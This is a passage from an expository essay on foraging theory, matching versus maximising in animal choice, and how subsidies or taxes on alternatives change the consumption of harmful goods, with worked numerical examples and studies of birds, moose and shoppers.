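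In this model, only energy matters, so the two prey are perfect substitutes. Baum compares foraging to a ratio schedule because more time spent searching brings in more prey.

The model also assumes that the forager knows all these quantities and recognises each item immediately. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reports that tests have consistently contradicted the all-or-nothing prediction. The evidence is mixed on whether the abundance of the poorer prey matters. But foragers do tend to choose prey that yield more energy per second of handling. Even a critic of the theory found this in over 75 per cent of the relevant studies.

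### Great tits at a conveyor belt

In *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977) tested the rule with five captive birds. A moving belt carried two types of mealworm prey past them, one more profitable than the other. One experimenter restocked the belt while another watched the bird on a video monitor. John Krebs recalled in an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977*, that he had caught four of the birds in Wytham Woods and raised the fifth by hand.

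When both types of prey rarely came past, the birds didn't discriminate between them. When the richer prey came more often, the birds ignored the poorer prey, however often it appeared. Both results fit the rule. The rule also predicts that the birds would change from eating everything to being selective in a single step, but the birds did not change this abruptly.

Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, presented birds with two types of mealworm in random order at four encounter rates. In 95 per cent of cases, the birds ate the richer prey when they met it. In 77 per cent of cases where the richer prey was scarcer than the threshold, their consumption of the poorer prey was statistically indistinguishable from always eating it. In 67 per cent of cases above the threshold, it was statistically different from always eating it. But the birds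 never excluded the poorer prey completely.

Baum infers from partial preferences in foraging that different prey are imperfect substitutes. That explanation doesn't work well here, because both prey were mealworms and should have supplied much the same nutrients.

### Mixing without a need for different foods

A bird may sometimes mistake one type of prey for the other. In the example with *λ*₁ = 0.1, eating a poorer item provides 3 units but takes time in which the bird could have gained about 3.33, a net loss of 0.33. Refusing a richer item saves the same amount of time but gives up 10 units, a net loss of 6.67. Since the second loss is twenty times the first, an uncertain bird should eat an item even if there is only a one in twenty chance that it is the richer type. This could explain why Berec and colleagues' birds ate almost all the richer prey but never excluded the poorer prey.

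Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, developed this idea into a model of birds searching for camouflaged prey. It predicts that the probability of attack varies between 0 and 1 as the relative frequency of the prey changes. The great tits in their experiments adjusted in the predicted direction, but slowly. Their choices were better suited to average conditions over several hours, extending into the previous day, than to current conditions.

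A bird can also recognise every item correctly but misjudge how common the richer prey is. Suppose it counts the richer items it met during its last 100 seconds of searching, and eats poorer prey only when there were eight or fewer. If the true average is ten, the count will by chance be that low about a third of the time. If the average is five, this rises to 93 per cent. The bird follows an all-or-nothing rule at every moment, but over a long session it eats about a third of the poorer prey when the average is ten and nearly all of it when the average is five. *A mechanistic model for partial preferences* (Berec and Krivan, 2000) studies a related case in which a predator knows only how many prey are within its range of perception, and those numbers vary from place to place.

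Krebs and colleagues suggested that their birds were sampling, eating some poorer prey to learn about the profitability and availability of each type. In the example, sampling one in ten of the poorer items reduces the forager's intake by only about 0.3 per cent if the two types are equally common. But eating the poorer prey mainly provides information about that prey. A bird can learn how often it meets the richer type without eating the poorer one, so it should sample less once it knows how profitable the poorer prey is. In their 1977 paper, Krebs and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish deliberate sampling from mistakes without a specific model of sampling. Krebs told Sridhar that researchers had since developed one.

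An animal's preferences may also change with its state. Stephens describes an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, chose between a constant food reward and a variable one with the same average. Juncos that were getting enough food to maintain their weight preferred the constant reward, and those getting less preferred the variable one. This may be because the average reward is too small to meet a hungry bird's needs, so the bird can meet them only by getting a larger one by luck. If a bird's reserves rise and fall during the day, it might choose one option exclusively in the morning and the other in the evening, and its total choices for the day would show a partial preference.

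Averaging over individuals can have the same effect. If five birds handle prey at different speeds, each has its own threshold. At some encounter rates, two of them might eat all the poorer prey they meet while the other three refuse it, so the group eats 40 per cent of it. Averaging can't fully explain the results of Berec and colleagues, because their birds never excluded the poorer prey completely.

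Competition for food is another explanation for partial preferences outside the laboratory. In Křivan's model, consumers make the richer prey scarcer by eating it. If they all refuse the poorer prey, the richer prey may fall below the threshold, making the poorer prey worth eating too. But if they all eat the poorer prey, they spend less time catching the richer prey, which can then recover. When the number of consumers is intermediate, they settle on eating some of the poorer prey, at the point where eating it neither helps nor harms an individual. This explanation doesn't apply to a single bird feeding from a belt that an experimenter keeps restocking.

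### Foods that supply different nutrients

Imperfect substitutability better explains partial preferences when foods differ in more than energy. Baum draws on David Rapport's 1980 and 1981 papers to treat scarce nutrients as complements, so the value of an extra item depends on more than its calories.

In 1975 Ronald Pulliam added nutrient requirements to diet theory. Boyer later modelled a predator with three kinds of prey and three dietary constraints, but two prey and one nutrient are enough to produce a partial preference. Suppose each poorer item in the example contains one milligram of calcium, the richer items contain none, and the forager needs an average of 0.02 milligrams a second. If it finds one of each type every 10 seconds of searching, it does best by eating a third of the poorer prey it meets. It then gets exactly enough calcium and takes in 0.660 units of energy a second,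 compared with 0.667 if it refused all the poorer prey.

If the poorer prey becomes twice as common, the forager should eat only a sixth of those it meets, because that still provides enough calcium. The poorer prey's abundance therefore affects the forager's choices, contrary to the rule based on energy alone.

### Moose, sodium and water plants

Gary Belovsky applied this idea to wild moose on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior. Botkin, Jordan and colleagues (1973), in *Sodium Dynamics in a Northern Ecosystem*, had found that the island's land plants contained very little sodium, while its submerged and floating plants were relatively rich in it. They estimated how much sodium the moose needed and suggested that the availability of sodium controlled the size of the moose population. Belovsky and Jordan (1978), in *The Time-Energy Budget of a Moose*, observed moose feeding there from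 late May to early September and surveyed the available food. They then calculated how much of each food the moose ate and how long it took to obtain.

Belovsky's 1978 diet model used linear programming, a method for finding the highest value of a straight-line formula within straight-line limits. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this leads to a mixed diet. Suppose a moose can eat 30 kilograms of fresh plants a day. Land plants provide 3 megajoules of energy per kilogram and no sodium, while water plants provide 0.5 megajoules and 0.2 grams of sodium. If the moose needed only energy, it would eat only land plants and get 90 megajoules. If it also needs 2 grams of sodium a day, it must eat 10 kilograms of water plants, which leaves room for 20 kilograms of land plants. This diet provides 65 megajoules, the most the moose can get while meeting its sodium requirement.

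The moose mixes its diet because the diet that would provide the most energy doesn't meet its sodium requirement. It isn't getting tired of land plants, since the energy value of each additional kilogram never changes. Even if land plants provided twice as much energy, the moose would still need 10 kilograms of water plants.

Belovsky reported a close match between predicted and observed diets, possibly too close. Later simulations that allowed for sampling error in the model's inputs produced a correlation as high as his in only 0.01 per cent of runs. Error in just one input made the predictions vary widely. The method can still be useful for less precise predictions. In *Predicting seasonal diet in the yellow-bellied marmot* (1997), a linear programming model correctly predicted the split between two broad groups of plants in eight of ten cases early in the season.

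Moose may have reasons besides sodium for eating water plants. *Aquatic Areas Provide High Nitrogen Forage for Moose (Alces alces)* reports that the water plants on Isle Royale contain more crude protein than the land plants moose prefer. An experimenter could test the role of sodium by providing salt separately. Belovsky's explanation would gain support if the moose then ate far fewer water plants, but protein or another benefit would be more likely if they ate as many as before.

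### How to separate the explanations

A mixed diet fits all these explanations, so an experimenter has to change one condition and see whether the mixture changes.

| Possible cause of partial preference | What the experimenter could change | What should happen if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing the two foods | Make them look more different | The animal chooses more selectively |
| Misjudging how common the richer food is | Deliver it at regular intervals | The switch at the threshold becomes sharper |
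| Sampling | Keep the foods the same for longer | The animal eats less of the poorer food |
| Changing state | Keep hunger and reserves steady | The animal settles on one food |
| Averaging over individuals | Plot each animal's choices separately | Each animal switches suddenly, at its own threshold |
| Competition | Test one animal and keep restocking the food | The partial preference disappears |
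| Needing different nutrients | Supply the missing nutrient separately | The animal stops eating the food that supplied it |

Researchers can test the last explanation with nutritional geometry. They plot how much of each nutrient an animal eats, first when it can mix foods freely and then when it has only an unbalanced food. Felton, Felton and colleagues (2016), in *The Nutritional Balancing Act of a Large Herbivore*, used this method with six captive moose at a Swedish zoo. They made two types of pellet with similar amounts of fat, fibre, minerals and vitamins. Crude protein made up about 24 per cent of the dry mass of one type and 9 per cent of the other, which contained more carbohydrate.

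The moose could eat as many pellets as they wanted, plus a small amount of willow. The researchers predicted that a moose maximising protein would choose the high-protein pellets and that one maximising energy would choose the low-protein pellets, because ruminants use energy from carbohydrates most efficiently. The researchers alternated weeks when both types were available with weeks when only one was. They moved the pellets around daily, so a habit of feeding at one spot couldn't explain a steady mixture.

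When the moose had both types of pellet, they combined them in specific proportions instead of maximising energy or protein. When they had only one type, their intake of non-protein energy stayed fairly stable while their protein intake varied. They also ate more willow, the available food closest to the balance they had chosen. Boredom with one type of pellet could explain the extra willow, but not the stable energy intake. Food was unlimited and the moose didn't have to search for it, so the experiment is stronger evidence that moose balance nutrients than that this balancing is the main cause of their mixed diet in the wild.

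In *Camera collars reveal macronutrient balancing in free‐ranging male moose during summer*, Spitzer, Ericson and colleagues (2024) followed three wild moose on a Norwegian island for five days, using collars that recorded 25 seconds of video every three minutes. The moose ate 25 foods but kept the ratio of protein to easily digested carbohydrates and fat close to 1 to 2.7. Willow made up about half of their diet, which could explain some of this consistency. But the moose also combined unbalanced foods in ways that kept their diet closer to the ratio than random mixing would have.

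Evidence from places with different plants makes it less likely that the ratio simply reflects what is available. *Macronutrient balancing in free‐ranging populations of moose* (Felton, Wam and colleagues, 2021) found a similarly close relationship between these nutrients in the stomach contents of wild Swedish moose, even though the animals had eaten very different foods. Spitzer and colleagues describe an earlier winter study in which moose that had little willow combined pine with shrubs from the heather family to get a similar balance of protein and carbohydrate.

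The Norwegian study provides less support for the idea that moose must get a set amount of sodium every day. The plants they ate tended to be low in sodium by the standards for domestic ruminants. Moose may need less sodium than those standards suggest, or they may make up the shortage over periods longer than five days.

Balancing nutrients doesn't explain every animal's diet. *Two wild carnivores selectively forage for prey but not amino acids* reports that the predators selected particular prey but did not select for amino acids, the building blocks of protein. If the available prey contain similar amino acids, a carnivore has little to gain by mixing them to balance its amino acids, and the energy each prey provides for the time spent catching and eating it may matter more.

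## Do animals maximise reward or match it?

Indifference curves and elasticities of substitution describe an agent that maximises value. If a pigeon divides its pecks by some other rule, its choices could mislead us about how well one outcome replaces another. The matching law may be such a rule. Matching and maximising lead to almost the same choices on two interval schedules, and to the same exclusive choice on two unequal ratio schedules, so researchers needed other arrangements to tell them apart.

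### Marginal returns and average returns

Howard Rachlin, Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Leonard Green defended maximisation theory. In their view, an animal behaves as if it compared every way of spending a session that the schedules allow and chose the most valuable one. Value can depend on rest and effort as well as food. When the animal divides its time in the best way, its marginal returns are equal, meaning that it would gain the same amount from a little more work at either option.

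Richard Herrnstein, William Vaughan and Drazen Prelec held that behaviour settles where average returns are equal. This is equivalent to the matching law, because *B*₁/*B*₂ = *r*₁/*r*₂ means that *r*₁/*B*₁ = *r*₂/*B*₂. Herrnstein and Vaughan proposed that animals reach this point by melioration, in which an animal shifts time towards whichever option has been yielding more reward per minute spent on it, until both yield the same or it has abandoned one. The animal does not consider how the shift will change what each option yields.

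Prelec uses an imaginary experiment to show how much the two rules can differ. On every trial, a person chooses A or B. A gives a reward with probability 0.03. B sets up a reward with probability 0.02 on each trial, and that reward stays available until the person next chooses B. If the person chose B on the previous trial, B gives a reward with probability 0.02. If the person has chosen A once since last choosing B, the probability is 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, and after twelve As it is 1 − 0.98¹³ = 0.231.

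The best pattern is twelve As followed by one B. It yields 12 × 0.03 + 0.231 = 0.591 rewards in 13 trials, or 4.55 per 100. Someone who always took the option more likely to be rewarded on the next trial would alternate between A and B. Matching would require roughly two Bs for every A, because only then is a choice of B no more likely to be rewarded than a choice of A.

| Pattern | Chance that a choice of A pays | Chance that a choice of B pays | Rewards per 100 trials |
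|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve As, then one B (maximising) | 3% | 23.1% | 4.55 |
| Strict alternation | 3% | 3.96% | 3.48 |
| About two Bs for each A (matching) | 3% | 3% | 3.00 |
| Always A | 3% | B never chosen | 3.00 |

The matcher does no better than someone who ignores B altogether. In the best pattern, B is chosen once in 13 trials and pays almost eight times as often per choice as A. A second B in those trials would raise B's total yield only from 0.231 to 0.246, because it would mostly collect rewards that the other B would have collected anyway. This gain of 0.015 is less than the 0.03 expected from the A it would replace, so a maximiser doesn't add it. A matcher responds to B's average yield, which would still be 0.123 per choice, four times A's, and so keeps moving towards B.

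Prelec compares this to eating lunch every day at a restaurant with two dishes. The plain dish is just as good however often it is eaten, while the exotic one is best when eaten rarely. A matcher would order the exotic dish so often that it became no more enjoyable than the plain one.

### One interval key and one ratio key

In Prelec's example, A is a variable-ratio schedule and B is essentially a variable-interval schedule. In *Is matching compatible with reinforcement maximization on concurrent variable interval variable ratio?*, Herrnstein and Heyman (1979) gave four pigeons a choice between these two kinds of schedule, and the pigeons approximately matched. By Prelec's account, they gave up about 60 rewards an hour on average, or 30 per cent of their total.

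The feedback functions show how the pigeons would have pecked if they had maximised reward. On a ratio schedule that requires 30 pecks on average, another peck always adds 1/30 of a reward. On an interval schedule it adds *a*(*r*/*B*)², where *B* is now the rate of pecking. If *a* is one peck, the two gains are equal when *r*/*B* is 1/√30, so a maximiser would make about 5.5 pecks per reward on the interval key and 30 on the ratio key. A strict matcher would make 30 on both. Because pigeons peck in bouts, Prelec thinks *a* is closer to three pecks, which raises the maximiser's figure on the interval key to about 9.5.

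The pecks of Herrnstein and Heyman's pigeons showed a bias of about 1.8 towards the ratio key. At that bias, a pigeon would make about 17 pecks per reward on the interval key, which is between the two predictions. The time they spent at each key showed a slight bias towards the interval key. The pigeons pecked faster while at the ratio key, so Prelec attributes the difference to the form of the pecks and regards the birds as matchers.

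Matching predicts that a pigeon that uses the ratio key won't gain from an improvement to the interval key. Every key it uses must yield the same reward per peck, so if the ratio key gives one reward per 30 pecks, the pigeon's total is its number of pecks divided by 30. Herrnstein and Heyman paired a 30-peck ratio schedule with interval schedules that offered 90, 120 or 240 rewards an hour. The two pigeons that used the ratio key substantially earned, on average, 269, 249 and 271 rewards an hour from both keys together, so they gained almost nothing when the interval key offered 150 more rewards an hour. The other two birds hardly used the ratio key, and their totals rose. This result comes from only two pigeons, but a maximiser could have collected many of the extra rewards by continuing to peck as before.

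The thesis *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* reports computer simulations of these schedules in which matching appeared whatever preference the simulated animal had. The rewards an animal obtains depend on its choices, so a matching ratio is weak evidence that the animal follows a matching rule. However, the simulations don't explain why real pigeons passed up so much food.

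### Rest as part of the reward

Rachlin, Kagel and Battalio suggested in 1980 that pigeons value leisure, meaning anything other than pecking and eating. A pigeon can rest while an interval schedule's clock runs, so one that spends more time at the interval key may get less food but more rest.

Prelec replied that leisure could explain why a pigeon pecks less overall, but not why it divides its pecks badly. Moving one peck from the interval key to the ratio key doesn't change how much the pigeon rests, and at the division Herrnstein and Heyman observed, it gets the pigeon more food. If pecks at the interval key take longer, the pigeon has even more to gain by moving them. Leisure could explain the division only if rest at one key were a different good from rest at the other. The pigeon's preferences would then depend on the schedule, so nobody could use them to predict its choices on a new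 one.

Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983), in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, tested the idea by removing most of the advantage of resting. Pigeons chose between two keys, each with its own ratio schedule. Pecks at the "plain" key counted only towards its own schedule, while pecks at the "shared" key counted towards both. The plain key therefore came closer to its next reward while the pigeon pecked the shared key, as it would on an interval schedule, but neither key came closer to a reward while the pigeon rested.

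Suppose both schedules require 30 pecks on average and the pigeon pecks at random moments. It does best by giving the shared key about 85 per cent of its pecks, which earns 5.6 rewards per hundred pecks. A meliorating pigeon would end up pecking only the plain key and earn 3.3 per hundred. As long as it used both keys, a peck at the plain key would be more likely to be rewarded than one at the shared key, because rewards would build up at the plain key while the pigeon pecked the shared one.

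Green and colleagues found the bias towards the shared key that maximisation theory predicts. Prelec calculated that a maximiser's bias in this arrangement should equal the square root of the ratio requirement, rising from about 3.9 at 15 pecks to 9.5 at 90. He examined data that Rachlin had published from an experiment by Green with the same arrangement, and the pigeons' biases did not follow that pattern. Their choices went in the direction that maximising requires, but fell short of the best division.

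Scarcity of food may also affect how animals choose. A Behaviorist Book Club summary describes a 1990 experiment in which six pigeons chose between a ratio key and an interval key. They pecked the ratio key more when sessions were shorter or portions of grain were smaller. We would expect this if pigeons trade food against something else they value, and give food more weight when they can get less of it.

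### The exchange of 1983

Prelec had also compared behaviour on single schedules. In a 1968 experiment, a pigeon pecked 72 times a minute on an interval schedule with an average wait of 5.4 minutes. If its pecks came at random moments, one more peck a minute would have added only about 1/150,000 of a reward a minute (1/(5.4 × 72 + 1)²). A ratio schedule that required 150,000 pecks per reward would offer the same marginal return, so a maximiser should peck just as fast on it, even though food would arrive only about once every 35 hours.

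Kagel, Battalio and Green (1983), in *Matching versus maximizing*, objected to this reasoning and presented data that they thought favoured maximisation. They argued that a few seconds of access to grain would not be worth hours of continuous pecking. Rachlin added that pecking continuously on such a schedule is different from pecking once for a small chance of food.

Prelec (1983), in *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory*, agreed that no pigeon would keep pecking for so little, but asked why the pigeon accepted the same marginal return on the interval schedule. The problem gets worse if food loses value as the pigeon gets more of it, because food would then be worth most on the ratio schedule, where it is very scarce. The average return gives a more believable answer. The pigeon was making about 390 pecks per reward, so a matcher should peck at the same speed on a ratio schedule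 of roughly 400.

Results from Vaughan's linear interval schedules support the same conclusion without relying on an estimate of a tiny marginal return. On these schedules, rewards accumulate at a steady rate until the pigeon collects them by pecking. A one-minute version delivers 60 rewards an hour as long as the pigeon pecks at least 60 times in the hour, and further pecks add nothing. Six pigeons nevertheless averaged 65 pecks a minute, much as they would on an ordinary interval schedule.

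A defender of maximisation could reply that pecking may have become more attractive than rest once the amount of food was fixed. Prelec answered with a thought experiment in which the same schedule rewards short pauses instead of pecks. The pigeon can still get the same maximum amount of food, so a maximiser should go on pecking as before, but it would be surprising if a real pigeon did.

Kagel and colleagues suggested that pigeons may not concentrate on the ratio key because each additional peck is more tiring. Suppose the effort of pecking is the square of the number of pecks. If effort depends on the total across both keys, 100 pecks take 10,000 units however the pigeon divides them. If effort is calculated separately for each key, 50 pecks on each take 5,000 units in total, while 90 on one and 10 on the other take 8,200. The pigeon has a reason to divide its pecks more evenly only in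 the second case. But in that case a peck at one key is an imperfect substitute for the same movement at the other, and Prelec saw no justification for that.

### A test that neither rule passed

In *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?*, Rachlin, Green and Tormey (1988) returned to the reason matching and maximising predict different choices between an interval key and a ratio key. Some rewards become available while the pigeon is working at the ratio key, but it has to go to the interval key to collect them. Rachlin and colleagues removed all the other rewards, so the pigeon could earn food only at the ratio key and collect it only at the interval key.

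Simple matching predicts that the pigeons will spend all their time in the interval component, because every reward arrives there. They would then earn nothing. Strict maximising predicts a bias towards the ratio component. The pigeons spent about 25 per cent of their time in the ratio component, so they did not simply match. But they earned only about a third of the rewards that strict maximising predicts.

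Rachlin and colleagues described how each side could explain the result. A maximiser that discounts delayed rewards might undervalue work whose reward comes only after it switches. A matcher might group the activities differently, for example by treating a spell of work and the visit that collects its reward as a single option. They concluded that matching and maximising are "compatible points of view" rather than rival theories of what choice fundamentally is.

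Discounting can make a pigeon's choices sensible from one moment to the next, but Prelec pointed out in 1982 that such a pigeon won't show consistent preferences among whole sessions. The indifference curves in substitutability experiments usually describe session totals, so a theory of momentary choices doesn't justify drawing them.

### Can any result refute maximisation?

Herrnstein complained in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990) that maximisation is too easy to defend against contrary evidence. Theorists infer utility from choices, so they can explain even a self-destructive choice by supposing that the person gets enough utility from it. Kagel writes in *Maximization theory vindicated* that the point actually chosen "is always the one with the highest assigned value". That statement can't be false if a theorist assigns the values afresh after each choice. Herrnstein admitted that reinforcement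 theorists can infer reinforcement from choices in the same way, and Prelec's explanation of the bias of 1.8 also gives matching theorists some room to fit their theory to the data.

The defence is that an agent's values have to stay the same when its budget changes, which experimenters can check with compensated price changes. Prelec's A and B allow a simpler test. Each trial takes one choice, so every pattern in the table requires the same number of responses. An animal that got 3.00 rewards per hundred trials when it could have had 4.55 would be getting less of the same food for the same work. No value function in which more food is better could explain that, unless it treated food from A and food from B as different goods or included some other disadvantage, such as the effort of switching. A theorist who adds the effort of switching can be asked to predict what happens when switching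 becomes easier.

One-way substitution, as with sugar and running, would also be evidence against maximisation if it still occurred under compensated price changes. But Prelec notes that a matching theory can allow it.

Herrnstein illustrated inconsistency with an example about money, based on informal questioning. Many people say they would take $100 tomorrow over $115 a week later, which implies a discount rate of more than 15 per cent a week. At 15 per cent a week, $140,000 in a year's time would be worth only $97.69, yet everyone he asked preferred it to $100 tomorrow. Most of those who had chosen the early $100 also switched to the $115 when both payments were a year further away.

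A theorist can fit all these answers by letting the discount rate fall as the delay gets longer. But a person who discounts this way will plan to wait for the $115 and then, a year later, take the $100, so their preferences today conflict with their preferences next year. Maximisation is therefore refutable if its defenders say in advance which outcomes count as the same and over what period the preferences should hold.

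### How an animal could follow either rule

On two interval schedules, the reward rate changes so little near its peak that Prelec doubted pigeons could find the peak. With average waits of 3 and 6 minutes, he calculated that dividing pecks evenly earns only 0.05 fewer rewards an hour than the best division, while chance makes the hourly total vary by about five. A pigeon that compared totals would need hundreds of hours to find the best division, yet many animals match within a session or two. Comparing the keys is much easier, because after an hour one has delivered about 20 rewards and the other about 10.

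This suggests that matching may be a way to approximate maximising with less computation. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* treats it as a compromise between earning rewards and limiting the brain's computation. This compromise loses almost no reward when both schedules are interval schedules, but it loses much more when one is a ratio schedule, which is where pigeons fail to maximise reward.

Recent work has not settled the argument. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) starts from maximisation and derives a model in which a pigeon uses the time since its last peck to decide whether to stay or switch. A key that the pigeon has just pecked has had little time to set up another reward, so switching soon after a peck makes sense, and pigeons do switch most often then. The model fitted four kinds of data from paired interval schedules, while melioration fitted fewer of them. But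 the model covers only those schedules, and the paper concludes that choice has several causes, which depend on the procedure.

Baum (2025) keeps the matching framework in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules*. He uses one model, with the same parameters for both kinds of schedule, to explain why animals respond faster on ratio schedules but stop responding on them when food is too infrequent. He attributes the difference in speed to the units of activity that each schedule selects. Prelec similarly suggested that pecks at the two kinds of key take different forms.

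### What a matcher's choices reveal about substitutes

A pigeon that matches may divide its choices in a way that depends little on how well one outcome substitutes for the other. Herrnstein and Heyman's pigeons got the same food from both keys. An observer who assumed they were maximising would have to explain their extra pecks at the interval key by a special liking for it or by separate costs, and so might credit the pigeons with tastes they didn't have.

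The error can also hide imperfect substitutes. The earlier agent with the value function ln(1 + *x*) + ln(1 + *y*) has a budget of €9, and *x* costs €1 while *y* costs €5. If it maximises, it buys some of each. If it compares the average value per euro from each outcome, it buys only *x*, because spending everything on *x* gives ln(10)/9, or about 0.26 per euro, while *y* never gives more than 0.2. It then starts to mix only when its budget exceeds about €13, compared with €4 for a maximiser. Someone who took it for a maximiser would think the outcomes were better substitutes than they are.

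Matching and maximising agree for some value functions. If the agent's value from each outcome is proportional to *x*^ρ or *y*^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, equalising average value per press on two independent ratio schedules gives the same equation as for a CES maximiser with *s* = ρ. With such a value function, a sensitivity of 0.5 on those schedules would imply σ = 2 under either rule. On interval schedules, the same sensitivity would imply σ = 2 for a matcher but σ = 1 for a maximiser.

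If an animal keeps choosing both rewards on independent ratio schedules, that is evidence that they are imperfect substitutes, even if the animal is a matcher. If the rewards kept the same relative value however much of each the animal had, a matcher, like a maximiser, would settle on whichever gave more value per press. But only a maximiser's choices show how much of one reward it would give up for a little more of the other.

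## When should an alternative draw an agent away from a harmful option?

An alternative that is better or easier to get should draw an agent away from a harmful option if it can replace enough of what that option provides. If the agent wants the two together, making the alternative easier to get can increase the harm. An option is harmful here if it later damages the agent or someone else, however much the agent values it when choosing.

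### Making the alternative cheaper

Suppose a person spends €100 a month on two goods. The harmful one always costs €1 a unit, and the harmless alternative costs €1 until someone subsidises it. If the person is a CES maximiser who gives both goods equal weight, they buy 50 units of each at first. When the alternative's price falls to *q*, they buy

100 / (1 + *q*^(1−σ))

units of the harmful good. The last row of the table is for a different person, who treats the goods as perfect substitutes but gets 1.5 times as much value from a unit of the harmful one.

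| Harmful units bought when the alternative costs | €1 | €0.90 | €0.50 | €0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 50 | 51 | 59 | 67 |
| σ = 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| σ = 2 | 50 | 47 | 33 | 20 |
| σ = 5 | 50 | 40 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Perfect substitutes, harmful good worth 1.5 times as much | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the alternative's price nearly eliminates harmful consumption at σ = 5, has no effect on it at σ = 1 and increases it at σ = 0.5. The effect depends on how much the person spends on the cheaper alternative. At σ = 5 they spend €94 on it, which leaves €6 for the harmful good. At σ = 0.5 they buy more of the alternative than before but spend only €41 on it, which leaves €59 for the harmful good. A cinema that halves the price of plain popcorn may sell more sugary drinks for this reason.

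An alternative can also improve without becoming cheaper. Making each unit go twice as far has the same effect as halving the price, so it too can increase purchases of the harmful option. But if the person comes to like the alternative more, and its weight rises from a half to two-thirds, they buy only 41 harmful units even at σ = 0.5.

### Thresholds and gradual change

The person in the last row values €100 of the harmful good as much as 150 units of the alternative, so they switch completely once the alternative's price falls below two-thirds of a euro. At €0.70 a unit, €100 buys only 143 units, and they buy none of the alternative. At €0.66 it buys 152, and they stop buying the harmful good. A trial of a 30 per cent discount would therefore show no effect, even though a 34 per cent discount would have ended harmful consumption.

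A group of such people can still respond gradually if, like the foraging birds, they have different thresholds. Suppose they value the harmful good between 1 and 2 times as much as the alternative and are spread evenly across that range. As the price of the alternative falls, a quarter of them will have switched at €0.80, half at €0.67 and everyone at €0.50.

The threshold is sharp only if the alternative, unlike the apple trees, keeps giving reward at the same rate. Suppose a person has a free evening of five hours, the harmful activity is always worth 10 an hour, and *t* hours of the alternative are worth 30√*t*. The person does best to spend 2.25 hours on the alternative and the remaining 2.75 hours on the harmful activity. The alternative gets less than half the evening even though it is worth 20 an hour on average, twice as much as the harmful activity.

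If prices return to their old level, a maximiser with fixed preferences returns to its old choices. But preferences may change, as they may have for the rat that went only part of the way back to its earlier consumption of root beer. A temporary policy can also change future prices. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) model an economy that uses clean and dirty inputs. If these are close enough substitutes, temporary taxes or subsidies can have a lasting effect because they redirect innovation towards the clean inputs. By the time the policy ends, the clean inputs have improved, so there is less reason to switch back.

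### What people do with the money they save

With a fixed budget, σ = 1 is the dividing line because everything the person saves on the alternative goes back into the same two goods. Casey, Jeon and Traeger (2023), in *The Macroeconomics of Clean Energy Subsidies*, derive a more general rule for clean and dirty energy. When a subsidy makes clean energy 1 per cent cheaper, the use of dirty energy changes by

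(η − σ) *k* per cent,

where *k* is clean energy's share of spending on energy. η is the price elasticity of demand for energy as a whole, the percentage by which total use rises when energy becomes 1 per cent cheaper. The subsidy therefore backfires if σ is less than η. A fixed budget makes η equal to 1.

If people want only a certain amount of what the two goods jointly provide, η is zero, and subsidising the alternative reduces purchases of the harmful good at any σ above zero. Suppose the person with σ = 0.5 wants only to stay as well off as before the subsidy and spends the rest of the €100 elsewhere. When the alternative's price halves, they buy 43 harmful units, instead of the 59 they would buy if they spent the full €100 on the two goods, and have €27 left over.

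For the United States, Casey and colleagues put η at about 1.09 and test two values of σ from earlier research. They simulate a 20 per cent subsidy, roughly the size of the Inflation Reduction Act's support for clean energy. Emissions rise by 1.6 per cent if σ is 0.95 and fall by 6.6 per cent if it is 1.85. An engineering model they use for comparison predicts a fall of 6 to 11 per cent, but it takes the demand for energy services as given and so leaves out much of the effect that could make a subsidy raise emissions.

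According to the 2023 paper, clean subsidies increase emissions "at standard parameter values". In a revised abstract, Casey and colleagues claim this only for "some commonly used parameter values". The value of σ may also depend on how long people have to adjust. In *Some Macroeconomic Evidence on Substitution*, Casey, Gao and Kruse-Andersen (2026) find that their model fits American data only if σ is close to one in the long run and well below one in the short run. A subsidy could therefore increase dirty energy use at first, unless total demand is also slow to respond, and have little effect on it later. Better storage and transmission would raise σ by making clean power available at more of the times and places where people now need fossil fuels.

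Experiments with groceries have given mixed results. In *The Influence of Taxes and Subsidies on Energy Purchased*, mothers chose from 68 common foods and drinks, and the experimenters changed some prices by 12.5 or 25 per cent. Taxing less healthy foods reduced the total calories the mothers bought. Subsidising healthier foods increased total calories and left the proportions of fat, protein and carbohydrate unchanged. *Taxing unhealthy foods may encourage healthier eating*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that the mothers spent their savings on chips and soda. That would fit the unchanged proportions, but total calories are a poor measure of harm because extra fruit adds calories too.

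In *Experimental analysis of the effect of taxes and subsides on calories purchased*, Epstein, Finkelstein and colleagues (2015) did not find the same increase. They asked 199 women to do a week's household shopping in an online store with about 6,000 products, under five sets of prices. The women knew they would receive the groceries from one randomly selected week, and the cost came out of their payment for taking part. Subsidising fruit, vegetables and bottled water improved the nutritional quality of what they bought, but neither these subsidies nor taxes on soft drinks, sweets and salty snacks significantly changed total calories.

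The women spent about the same amount under every set of prices, much like the person with €100. For each 1 per cent off the price of the subsidised foods, they bought about 1.5 per cent more calories from them, so they probably spent more on those foods and less on everything else, as the person does when σ is above 1. However, the reductions Epstein and colleagues report under the subsidies were in grains and in a category of mostly fats, oils and sugars. Vegetables may replace bread more readily than they replace lemonade. If so, subsidising vegetables would do little to reduce soft drink consumption.

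### Raising the cost of the harmful option

A tax that doubles the harmful good's price makes it twice as expensive as the alternative, as does a subsidy that halves the alternative's price. But €100 under the tax buys only as much as €50 under the subsidy. A CES agent buys the two goods in the same proportions in both cases, so it buys exactly half as many harmful units under the tax as under the subsidy.

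The last two columns give the budget the person would need to be as well off as they originally were with €100.

| σ | Harmful units, alternative at half price | Harmful units, harmful good at double price | Budget to offset the doubled price | Budget to offset removing the harmful good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 29 | €146 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | €141 | No amount is enough |
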